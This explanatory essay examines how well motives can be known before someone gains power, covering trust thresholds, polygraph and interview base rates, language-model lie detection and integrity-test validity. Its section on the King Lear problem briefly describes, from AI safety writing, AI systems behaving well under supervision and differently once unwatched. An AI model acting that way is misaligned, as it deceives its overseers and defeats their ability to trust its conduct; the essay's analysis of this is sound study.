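# How reliably a person's motives can be known before they are given power

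## What would it take to know someone well enough to give them power?

Voters, boards, employers and governments regularly give people power before seeing how they will use it. They judge candidates by their careers, references and interviews, and for some posts by a background investigation or a psychological test. Nearly all of this evidence concerns conduct. But the choosers want to know a candidate's motive, meaning what he or she is trying to bring about, and past conduct may not reveal it. A treasurer with twenty years of clean accounts may care about the charity, or may never have had an opportunity to steal that seemed worth the risk.

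AI makes this question pressing because someone decides what powerful AI systems do. With enough of these systems, a few people could carry out projects that used to need thousands of employees, officials or soldiers, any of whom could refuse.

### Motives, incentives and safeguards

A bank can rely on a cashier's motives, on incentives, or on structural safeguards to prevent theft. It relies on motives if the cashier is honest and would leave the money alone even if nobody counted it. It relies on incentives if the cashier wants to keep the job and knows that the manager counts the till every evening. A structural safeguard is a rule or arrangement that limits harm whatever the motives of the person in the post. For example, the bank may keep little cash at the counter and fit the vault with two locks, so that even a determined thief could not take much.

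Philosophers disagree about how much of this counts as trust. Annette Baier held that trusting people means counting on their goodwill, which is why we can feel betrayed by a friend but only disappointed by a broken alarm clock. Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people take others' interests into account out of self-interest, because they want the relationship to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* challenges Hardin's view with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He is reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* uses the word "assurance" instead of "trust" for confidence based on a partner's incentives. For anyone handing out power, the choice of word matters less than whether the trustworthiness will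 last. The kind Hardin described lasts only while the person needs the relationship, and someone who gains enough power may stop needing it.

A clerk with a till and an intelligence analyst with a security clearance both have limited access. The analyst can do far more damage, but someone else controls what each of them can reach, may notice misuse, and can dismiss or prosecute them. Power is unchecked when nobody else can stop, reverse or punish its misuse in time. Most posts fall somewhere between, and a post can become less checked over time. A president who has learned to dismiss judges and postpone elections has mostly unchecked power. As checks weaken, there are fewer incentives and safeguards to rely on, until the person's motives are the only remaining reason to trust them.

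Incentives and safeguards also hide motives while they are in place. If the manager counts the till every evening, honest and dishonest cashiers behave alike, so after twenty years of correct counts the bank has learned mainly that its counting works.

### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whose wife is president of the AI company Anthropic, calls this difficulty the King Lear problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. The problem is that how someone behaves under supervision is weak evidence of how they will behave after it ends. Shakespeare's Lear gives up his throne and divides his kingdom after asking his daughters how much they love him. The two who inherit act devoted while he is deciding, then treat him with contempt once they rule. Karnofsky was writing about AI systems, but he took the problem from human life.

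Karnofsky compares the problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on real roads and work out how the cheating device operated. Neither method works well for judging people before they are given power. The equivalent of a road test is to give someone power and watch what they do, by which time it is too late to act on the result, and nobody can inspect a candidate's motives directly.

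The King Lear problem differs from what Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while hiding a doping programme. Armstrong was cheating while he was under scrutiny, so better scrutiny could have caught him sooner. Someone like Lear's daughters may do nothing wrong during the test, in which case closer observation finds nothing and may make it clearer to her that she is still being judged.

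A candidate can also go wrong without plotting anything. *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes this kind of failure in an AI system. The system had not been plotting, but as it grew more capable it worked out something inconvenient that it could not have worked out before. Similarly, a candidate may sincerely promise restraint without ever having faced a situation where restraint means giving up something they want, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag that promise.

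Supervised conduct is better at exposing bad motives than confirming good ones. Stealing in front of a manager reveals a lot about an employee, but not stealing reveals little, because an honest employee and a patient thief would both behave well while watched. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky repeats an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only an interview or a work trial. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the money. The child can't see references or résumés. Real employers can, but a reference usually describes how someone behaved while answering to the person who wrote it.

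### How much risk of betrayal is acceptable

Nobody can be certain about another person, so the practical question is how much doubt is acceptable for a given post. The sociologist James Coleman answered it by treating trust as a bet. The first case in his 1981/82 lecture *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* is a telephone call to Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his vessel without cash. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, without a contract or any paperwork. He knew what the bank could lose and roughly what it could gain in future business, but he did not know whether the man would repay the bank.

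Let G be the gain if the person keeps the trust, L the loss if the person betrays it, and p the probability of betrayal. Handing over the power has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive only when

p < G / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the highest probability of betrayal at which entrusting someone is still worth the risk. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is ten times the gain, the threshold falls to about 9%. It is about 1% at a hundred times and about 0.1% at a thousand times. Coleman states the same condition as odds, with the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing having to exceed L/G.

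Coleman's rule assumes a bettor who is neutral about risk. Someone who fears ruin more than they value an equal gain should accept an even smaller chance of misplaced trust. G is the gain over the next best arrangement, so if a committee would do the job nearly as well as the brilliant candidate, G is small. Setting L at a thousand times G is only an illustration, and for power over a whole country that figure could be far too low.

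The three grounds for reliance affect different parts of this formula. Good motives and good incentives both lower p. Vetting improves the estimate of each candidate's p, and so the choice among candidates, but does not change p itself. Structural safeguards reduce L. If they cut the worst loss from a thousand times the gain to ten times, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9%, and someone too risky to make a dictator can then be a sensible choice to chair a committee.

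### How much evidence would show it

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate for a post is 0.1%. A rule from medical statistics, the rule of three, shows how long a clean record would have to be. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) described the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

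This is arguably too strict. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can lead to bad decisions later, and recommends using all the available information instead. The trust threshold calls for a best estimate of p, not a bound. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean trials they would put the chance of failure on the next one at 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.1% after about 1,000 trials. An employer with good reason to think most cashiers are honest would need fewer trials. But the estimate would then depend much more on the prior belief, and for unchecked power that belief would have to be based on the people who have held such power before, who are few and not much like most candidates.

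The larger difficulty is that the trials must be comparable with one another and with the case being predicted. Stine and Foster's textbook *Statistics for Business* states that the rule of three applies to independent events with a constant probability of failure. If a cashier works 3,000 days, or about twelve years, without stealing, that record is decent evidence about the next day at the same till, but much weaker evidence about a day when the vault is open and the cameras are off. The probability of theft by someone waiting for a large enough prize is near zero on ordinary days and rises to near one when that prize is available.

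Nobody has held unchecked power on 3,000 separate occasions, or even a dozen, so no such record of trials exists. Nobody could safely build one either, because by definition nobody could undo the first failure. Pooling the records of many rulers would give a failure rate for the group, but anyone choosing a ruler would still have to pick out the exceptions, which is hard for rare traits even with a good test.

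### Designing for knaves

An old response is to design the post so that motives matter less. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume cited the established maxim among political writers that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". Hume endorsed the maxim but called it "false in fact". Most people are not knaves in private life, he thought, but they behave worse in groups, because a man who does wrong for his party can count on its approval, so the fear of disgrace no longer restrains him. An assembly also acts by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the honest minority makes no difference. His remedy was to divide power so that each body serves the public by pursuing its own interest.

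Hume's classic argument for designing government as if everyone were a knave still depends on a few people being better than that. In his example, the House of Commons of his day controlled the money and could, he argued, have taken every other power from the Crown. It held back because the Crown had offices to give away and enough members wanted one. Individual incentives, with some help from what Hume calls the honest and disinterested part of the house, restrained a body that no formal check could restrain.

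A second argument for the maxim does not depend on how common knaves are. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes this argument before criticising it. Harm grows disproportionately as conduct departs from the ideal, so designers should plan for the worst case rather than the average citizen. The trust threshold rests on the same reasoning, since when L is a thousand times G, it is not enough that 99% of candidates are decent.

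Critics argue that rules designed for knaves can turn honest people into knaves. Bruno Frey, an economist at Zurich, calls this effect "crowding out", in which people who would have behaved well for their own reasons stop doing so when they feel controlled or distrusted. Frey and colleagues support the theory with tax data from Swiss cantons. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after allowing for audits, fines and tax rates. That fits the theory, but cantons differ in other ways, and a tradition of civic honesty could explain both the direct democracy and the lower concealment.

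Experiments give cleaner evidence. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) reviewed 41 experiments and found that incentives undermined ethical motives in most. He also describes a field trial in which six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Parents seem to have begun treating lateness as something they could buy.

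The general size of the effect remains unsettled. In a laboratory game by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player decides how much money to pass to another, who may first impose a small compulsory minimum. Players who imposed a low or medium minimum ended up with less than those who imposed none. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran the low and medium versions three more times with 364 students and found mostly small costs, which rarely outweighed the benefit of control. But Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control*, found that introducing a control mechanism reduced the performance of online workers, mainly on difficult tasks. The strength of enforcement may matter too. In a model and laboratory test by Bohnet, Frey and Huck, people kept contracts when enforcement was weak or strong but broke them when it was moderate, which was enough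 to displace trustworthiness but not enough to replace it.

None of these subjects held anything like unchecked power, and Frey (2002), in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, still recommends rules strict enough to deter exploitation, provided they convey trust in citizens and politicians. For the most dangerous posts, strict rules are the better choice even if they crowd out some virtue. If a safeguard cuts the worst loss from a thousand times the gain to ten times, crowding out would have to make betrayal about ninety times as likely before the safeguard did more harm than good, whereas the fines in Haifa doubled lateness.

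## Can a test or an interview catch the rare person who will betray trust?

Security agencies can't wait twelve years for a clean record before filling sensitive posts, so they interview applicants, check their backgrounds and, in the United States, often give them a lie-detector test. Such a test can be right about most people and still be nearly useless for finding a traitor, because traitors are so rare.

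### Why a fairly accurate test fails

Two numbers describe how well a test separates guilty people from innocent ones. Sensitivity is the share of guilty people whom it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. An employer looking at a failed test needs a different number, the chance that this particular person is guilty, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. Let s be the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, meaning the share of guilty people among all those who take the test. Then

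predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

If very few of the people who take a test will betray trust, even a low false positive rate can mean that more trustworthy people fail it than untrustworthy ones.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, a manager who calls everyone loyal without testing them is right 99.9% of the time. A test improves on that only if it flags more spies than loyal employees. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16% does so only when more than one in six employees is a spy.

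Those error rates come from a worked example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council scientific review of polygraph testing for security screening. In the example, 10,000 government employees take a polygraph test, and 10 of them are spies. The review assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The committee thought a real polygraph would do worse. The agency giving the test can choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure, and the review calculates the results for three thresholds.

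| Setting | Spies caught, of 10 | Innocent people flagged, of 9,990 | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

On the strict setting, about 199 of every 200 employees who fail are innocent. On the lenient setting, 8 of the 10 spies pass. The test still classifies about 99.5% of employees correctly on that setting, but the manager who tested nobody was right about a larger share of them.

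The same test works much better on criminal suspects, because a larger share of them are guilty. The National Research Council committee calculated that if 10,000 suspects take it and half are guilty, the strict setting flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so a suspect who fails is guilty 83% of the time. After years of such cases, a detective could reasonably trust the polygraph and still be badly wrong about how well it would work at a weapons laboratory.

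Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every mistake equally, though, and missing a spy is usually far worse than flagging a loyal clerk. The strict setting flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches. That could be acceptable if the spy has access to nuclear secrets and the people flagged only have to sit another interview. But if they are dismissed, the agency loses 16% of its loyal staff to remove 8 spies.

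### Testing again

Giving a second test to everyone who fails the first would clear most of the innocent people, but it would also miss more spies. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the strict polygraph and is independent of it, so that an innocent person who failed the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. About 6 of the 8 spies would fail again, as would about 256 of the 1,598 innocent people. A third such test would leave about 5 spies and 41 innocent people. Someone who failed all three would have an 11% chance of being a spy, but about half of all the spies would have passed one of the tests.

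The agency could instead flag anyone who fails either of two tests. It would then catch between 9 and 10 of the spies, but it would also flag about 2,940 innocent people.

Real tests are not independent. Someone who sweats when a stranger asks about treason will probably sweat the next time too, and a spy who has learned to control his reactions can do it twice. A background investigator who knows that an applicant failed the polygraph may see an ordinary foreign friendship as sinister. The National Research Council committee noted that such dependence reduces what a second test can add. In the extreme case, the same people fail every time, and the group that fails still contains 8 spies and 1,598 innocent people after any number of tests.

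Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate one. A woman with a suspicious mammogram, for example, can have a biopsy. The National Research Council committee knew of no more accurate test that could follow a polygraph in security screening.

### How polygraph screening works

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while a person answers questions. No known bodily reaction occurs only when people lie, so examiners compare reactions to different questions. In the most common format, relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, while comparison questions concern vaguer misdeeds that most people have committed. In theory, innocent people worry more about the comparison questions and guilty people more about the relevant ones. But an innocent person who dreads a false accusation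 may react to the relevant questions just as a liar would.

In a criminal inquiry, the relevant question can be exact, such as whether the person took a particular file home yesterday. In screening there is no known incident to ask about, so the examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An honest employee who once complained about work to her husband may not know the truthful answer. Such questions also resemble the comparison questions, which makes the difference in reactions harder to interpret.

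A National Research Council committee based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies. The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers, and had a median accuracy index of 0.86. The median for seven sets of real criminal cases was 0.89. Results varied widely. In studies with a false positive rate of about 10%, the test detected between 43% and 100% of the liars.

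The committee thought these figures overstated accuracy in ordinary use. Volunteers lying about a staged theft have little to lose. In studies of real cases, researchers often relied on confessions to establish who had lied, and a failed test can prompt an examiner to press for a confession. A guilty person who passed would therefore seldom appear in the data. People can also alter every reaction that the polygraph measures, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to train its agents to do so.

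Hardly any of this research concerned screening. One simulated study of a test for espionage and sabotage reached an index of 0.90, but examiners could look for an innocent explanation when they flagged a truthful volunteer, and some of those volunteers were then dropped from the data. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security posts at Atlanta's airport. The tests reached 0.81 on questions about matters such as convictions, bankruptcies and marijuana, but the study fell below the committee's minimum standard of quality. The committee knew of no study that followed new employees to see whether their polygraph scores predicted later security violations.

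### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of screening can accept all this and still argue that it frightens off spies and gets people to confess. Their best anecdote is about John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for the Soviet Union. The committee heard that his handlers told him to refuse any promotion to a post that required a polygraph test. Examiners also learn a lot from what people admit before and during the test. The FBI told the committee that it might reject applicants because they admitted a felony, revealed something they had left off the application, or seemed to be trying to beat the machine, and none of these reasons depends on the polygraph chart alone.

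The committee accepted that screening probably has some of these benefits, though it found no direct research on deterrence. It compared the effect to that of a fake window sticker advertising a burglar alarm. Any procedure that people believed in would work about as well.

But deterrence gives a would-be spy a reason to behave, or to stay in a junior post, only for as long as someone can make him take the test. It does not reveal his motives, and a ruler with unchecked power could abolish the tests.

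Screening can also do harm when officials trust it too much. The committee found that many counterintelligence officials believed someone who passes is "cleared". But in its example, passing a test on the lenient setting lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Actual programmes seem to have been lenient. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 3% of people reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. Some spies have passed. False positives can do harm too. At the CIA, several hundred officers once had unresolved polygraph results that stalled their careers, sometimes for years.

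Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988, after the Senate heard an estimate that 400,000 workers a year were harmed by wrongly failing the tests. But it exempted government agencies, and 62% of police departments required applicants to take a polygraph test, according to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) reports that Congress also told the department to revamp its polygraph programme and take the committee's review into account.

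The Pentagon was still relying on polygraphs in 2026, when it tested staff to find a leaker. *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (Schneid, 2026) described the search as sweeping. A leak is a specific incident, which suits the polygraph, but each extra person tested lowers the base rate of leakers. With one leaker among 1,000 people, the odds are as bad as in the spy example. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, wrote that 27 years at the CIA had left him wary of the certainty the tests appear to convey.

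### What interviewers can tell

Most employers rely on their own judgement of the person they interview. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They spotted 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies. An interviewer with those error rates who screened the committee's 10,000 employees would accuse about 5 of the 10 spies and 3,900 innocent people. Someone he accused would have a 0.12% chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1% for an employee picked at random.

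Experience barely makes people better at detecting lies. In studies that compared them, police officers and other professionals averaged about 55.5% accuracy and lay people about 54%, and more confident judges were no more accurate. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested whether people fail because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs away, and concluded that the weakness of the signs was the main limit. If so, teaching interviewers to watch for signs such as averted eyes will not help much.

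A more promising approach is to make lying harder, for example by asking for a story in reverse order or asking questions that a liar will not have prepared for. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which interviews designed to increase mental effort reached 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. They caution that researchers have often validated methods like this on small samples, using the same cases to set the scoring rule and to test it. Even if the 71% figure is right and applies equally to liars and truth-tellers, these interviews would flag 7 of the 10 spies and about 2,900 innocent people.

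These studies mostly ask people to judge a statement on its own. A real interviewer can call a former employer or ask to see bank records, and may do much better because of that outside evidence.

### Can machines do better?

Software beats unaided people at spotting lies in text. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 computer models and estimated an accuracy of 74.4% on sets with equal numbers of true and false statements. Trained people who carefully score statements by hand do about as well, and the software's accuracy seems to have improved little in 25 years of development. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods, perhaps because most researchers only gave them instructions instead of training them for the task.

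The test conditions usually favored the software. About 42% of the research reports used fake reviews, whose writers risk almost nothing. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset, where accuracy was nearly 5 percentage points lower on average. Some models did no better than chance when the subject changed, including one kind that could detect false opinions but not false intentions, which are what someone choosing whom to trust with power needs to detect.

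The models had the trouble with rare lies that Meehl and Rosen had predicted. When 90% of the statements in a dataset were of one kind, either true or false, the models' accuracy averaged about 84%. Always guessing the more common kind would have scored 90%.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether 700 statements were truthful. Some statements came from court trials and from interviews with students who denied cheating, so at least some of the speakers had a real reason to lie well. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as for people. The researchers also had the models apply seven theories of deception. The share of statements judged truthful ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory, much as moving a polygraph's pass mark changes how many people pass, but average accuracy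 stayed between 51% and 59%.

Stronger models existed by late 2026 and might do better, but they would have the same few signs to work with. High scores on real cases can also be misleading. Markowitz and Levine mention earlier work in which language models scored nearly 80% on trial transcripts, but researchers often infer who lied at a trial from the court's decision, so a model could score well by predicting verdicts.

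Researchers who use brain scans to detect lies compare blood-oxygen signals when people lie and when they tell the truth, according to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024). They assume that a liar must suppress the true answer. Most experiments have used volunteers whom researchers told to lie, so nobody knows how well scans would work on people with a career or their freedom at stake. A spy who has lived a cover story for years may have little need to suppress the truth. Systems that analyse voices and faces are no better established. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reports that critics say AI scanning of speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and will compound errors.

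### What screening can still do

The committee recommended that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. This works best when other evidence has already reduced the number of suspects. Suppose access logs show that only 100 of the 10,000 employees could have copied a stolen file, and 5 of those 100 are spies. The strict test would flag 4 spies and about 15 innocent people, few enough to investigate individually. Investigators can then look for payments, contacts and missing documents. But they will find nothing on someone who has not yet done anything wrong, so investigation does not solve the King Lear problem.

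Choosing one person for a powerful post is in one way easier than screening a workforce, because the chooser can turn away many honest candidates. Suppose that one candidate in ten would abuse unchecked power, and that a test flags 80% of those and 16% of the rest. No lie detector has been shown to predict future abuse this well, but passing such a test would cut the risk from 10% to 2.6%. Passing four independent tests of this kind would cut it to about 0.04%, below the 0.1% threshold for trusting someone when the harm from betrayal would be a thousand times the gain from trust. About half the honest candidates would pass all four.

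Now suppose the one in five would-be abusers who passed the first test are good liars who would pass any test of that kind. The later tests would then remove only honest candidates. Among those who passed all four, the risk would be about 4%, higher than after the first test.

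## What do integrity and personality tests predict?

After the 1988 ban on most private use of lie detectors, businesses became more interested in written tests of honesty. By 1990 an estimated 5,000 to 6,000 American firms were using them, mostly to screen applicants for jobs such as shop assistant, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), written for Congress. Researchers know more about how well these tests predict conduct than about how well polygraph screening does, because they have often tracked people after they were hired to see whether those with worse scores behaved worse.

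### What the tests ask

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as "do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, a set of slides by the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Sackett, lists other common topics, including how many people steal, how easy it is, how harshly employers should punish it, and whether the applicant has ever done it. The tests are based on the assumption that thieves tend to see theft as normal and excusable.

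Personality-based tests are designed to hide their purpose. Applicants may have to say how often they blush or whether they make their beds, or answer true or false to "you would never talk back to a boss or a teacher". The designers are trying to measure broader traits, such as dependability and self-control, which they expect to predict many kinds of misconduct.

People who do well on integrity tests usually do well on personality tests too. In *Mapping Integrity in the Domain of Trait Personality*, Laginess (2016) gave 436 psychology students two integrity tests and two personality questionnaires, and found that the integrity tests mostly covered conscientiousness and agreeableness. Conscientious people are careful, reliable and disciplined, and agreeable people are considerate and cooperative, but someone with both traits could still want power for bad reasons.

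### The dispute over validity

The usual measure of how well a test works is its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and the later behaviour the employer wants to predict. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't predict the behaviour, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) pooled 665 coefficients for the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security. A journal published it in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Its best-known result is a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. That figure comes from only 23 of the coefficients, covering 6,674 people, because most studies had not tested applicants first and collected the ratings later.

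Psychologists use the term counterproductive work behaviour for theft, fraud, sabotage, absence and other acts that harm an employer. Using broad measures of such behaviour that excluded employees' self-reports, Ones and colleagues found a validity of 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the validity of overt tests was only 0.13.

Nearly twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test. The validity for job performance was 0.15 overall, 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in other studies. For counterproductive work behaviour, it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employee records and 0.11 when they used reports by others.

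The earlier team, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, rejected these results in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012). They objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data, included scales that were not integrity tests, and mishandled the correction for range restriction. This correction is needed because the people an employer hires are usually more alike than the applicants, which makes a test look weaker than it is. They also argued that the gap between publishers' studies and the rest could have causes other than bias.

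The publishers also criticized the meta-analysis. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) alleged coding errors and objected to the exclusion of several kinds of evidence, including laboratory experiments and studies that tracked a whole business's results over time. They noted that employers usually combine integrity tests with other methods.

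In their reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) said they had set out to learn whether the tests predict what individual employees do. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria. Some of the excluded studies compared integrity tests with polygraph results and reported validities as high as 0.80. That agreement is weak evidence that integrity tests work, because polygraphs are themselves unreliable.

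Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, examined why the two analyses disagreed. They compared the analyses' results for the same kind of study, in which researchers had tested applicants and later measured their conduct without asking them about it. The choice of studies, the statistical corrections and chance all seemed unlikely to explain the gap. Sackett and Schmitt could not investigate further because neither team had published a full list of the results it had used.

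Later work has not settled the matter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated a 2022 estimate of 0.31 for the validity of integrity tests in predicting job performance. That estimate was an average of the two rival ones, which came to 0.44 and 0.18 after their own corrections. They also found that validity varies a lot between settings and would be below 0.05 in about one in ten. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, had the highest validity of the methods they compared, at 0.42, while unstructured interviews had a validity of 0.19.

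Job performance is the wrong outcome to predict for anyone worried about betrayal, since an embezzler may be excellent at the rest of the job. The two teams still disagree widely about how well the tests predict broad misconduct, but even the more optimistic team found a validity of only 0.13 for theft.

### What a coefficient is worth

Suppose 10% of applicants would offend, and an employer hires the half with the better scores. The table shows the share of those hired who would offend, assuming test scores and the underlying tendency to offend are both normally distributed.

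| What researchers compared with test scores | Validity | Offenders among those hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft, overt tests (Ones and colleagues) | 0.13 | 8.2% |
| Misconduct in employee records (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | 0.15 | 7.9% |
| Broad misconduct, personality-based tests (Ones and colleagues) | 0.29 | 6.0% |
| Broad misconduct, overt tests (Ones and colleagues) | 0.39 | 4.6% |
| Misconduct that employees admitted (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | 0.42 | 4.3% |

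For a chain of shops hiring 1,000 clerks, even a validity of 0.15 means about 21 fewer offenders, which could easily repay the cost of a questionnaire. It is much less useful to someone filling a single powerful post with a trust threshold of 0.1%. An employer able to take only the best-scoring applicant in every hundred would still face a risk of about 4.5% at a validity of 0.15, or about 0.4% at a validity of 0.42 if the correlation held among such extreme scores.

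In all the theft studies that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, between 73% and 97% of the people who failed an integrity test had no known theft against them. In one study, 3,790 people took a test and were hired regardless of their score. Management later caught 91 of them stealing, of whom 75 had failed the test and 16 had passed. Hiring only those who passed would have cut the share of known thieves from 2.4% to 1.0%, but it would also have meant turning away 2,220 people, 2,145 of whom were not known to have stolen anything.

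### Undetected wrongdoing

Test publishers replied that many of the people who failed may have stolen without anyone noticing, and they could well be right. In a survey of more than 9,000 American employees, 35% of those in retail admitted to some kind of theft, as did 33% in hospitals and 28% in manufacturing. If the true rate at the company in that study was similar, most of its thieves were recorded as honest.

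Researchers have no reliable record of who did wrong, so they can't properly check how accurate a test is. They call this the criterion problem. Thieves who are never caught get counted as honest. If only luck decides who is caught, this error weakens the correlation between test scores and theft, and the test is better than it looks. But the thieves who know which answers sound honest may also be better at hiding their thefts. The test would then seem to have been right to pass them, and it could be worse than it looks.

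Ones and colleagues considered whether poor records could explain the low validity they found for theft. They calculated that correcting for even very unreliable records would raise it only from 0.13 to 0.20. But their correction treats errors in the records as random, so it can't account for thieves who are good at both passing tests and avoiding detection.

Asking employees what they have done captures undetected offences. However, all the studies of this kind in the 1992 analysis collected the admissions at about the same time as the test scores, so none tested whether scores predict later behaviour. Among current employees, overt tests had a corrected correlation of 0.99 with admitted misconduct, which is higher than any questionnaire achieves when forecasting behaviour. Some overt tests themselves ask about past theft, so a person who admits it on one form will probably admit it on the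 other. Such a person may also be more honest than a thief who denies everything and passes. The figures of 0.42 from self-reports and 0.15 from records therefore probably err in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

### Faking

Most applicants can guess that telling an employer "everybody steals" will count against them. According to Sackett, people score substantially better on integrity tests when experimenters tell them to fake a good result. He adds that real applicants don't fake enough to make the tests useless, since their scores still predict conduct to some extent.

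Newer research on personality tests in general is less reassuring. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*, compared job applicants with people for whom little depended on the result, such as existing employees. In matched studies, the tests had a validity of 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when people were applying for a job. Loy and colleagues attribute much of the difference to faking, and recommend that employers treat evidence from low-stakes settings as provisional.

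Some designers have tried to make it harder to guess which answer makes a person look honest. In one sample question, the test-taker must explain why American cars have become more reliable. One answer is that carmakers used to know less about building cars, and another is that they once built bad cars on purpose to sell more repair parts. In theory, people inclined to misconduct are quicker to see hostile motives in others. These tests are hard to fake until test-takers work out their purpose.

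Someone who wants a powerful post in order to abuse it has a strong reason to work out which answers the test rewards, and could study it for months or pay for coaching. Ordinary applicants, such as those for a clerk's job, may fill in the form without much thought. The average effect of faking among them could therefore be small even if the test is useless against the most dangerous candidate.

### From petty theft to grave betrayal

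Most of the wrongdoing in this research is minor. In the survey of retail employees, misusing the staff discount counted as theft, and 29% had done it. Only 7% had taken goods, and 3% had taken or borrowed money without permission. Broad measures of misconduct also include lateness and absence, which are common enough to study but have little to do with treason.

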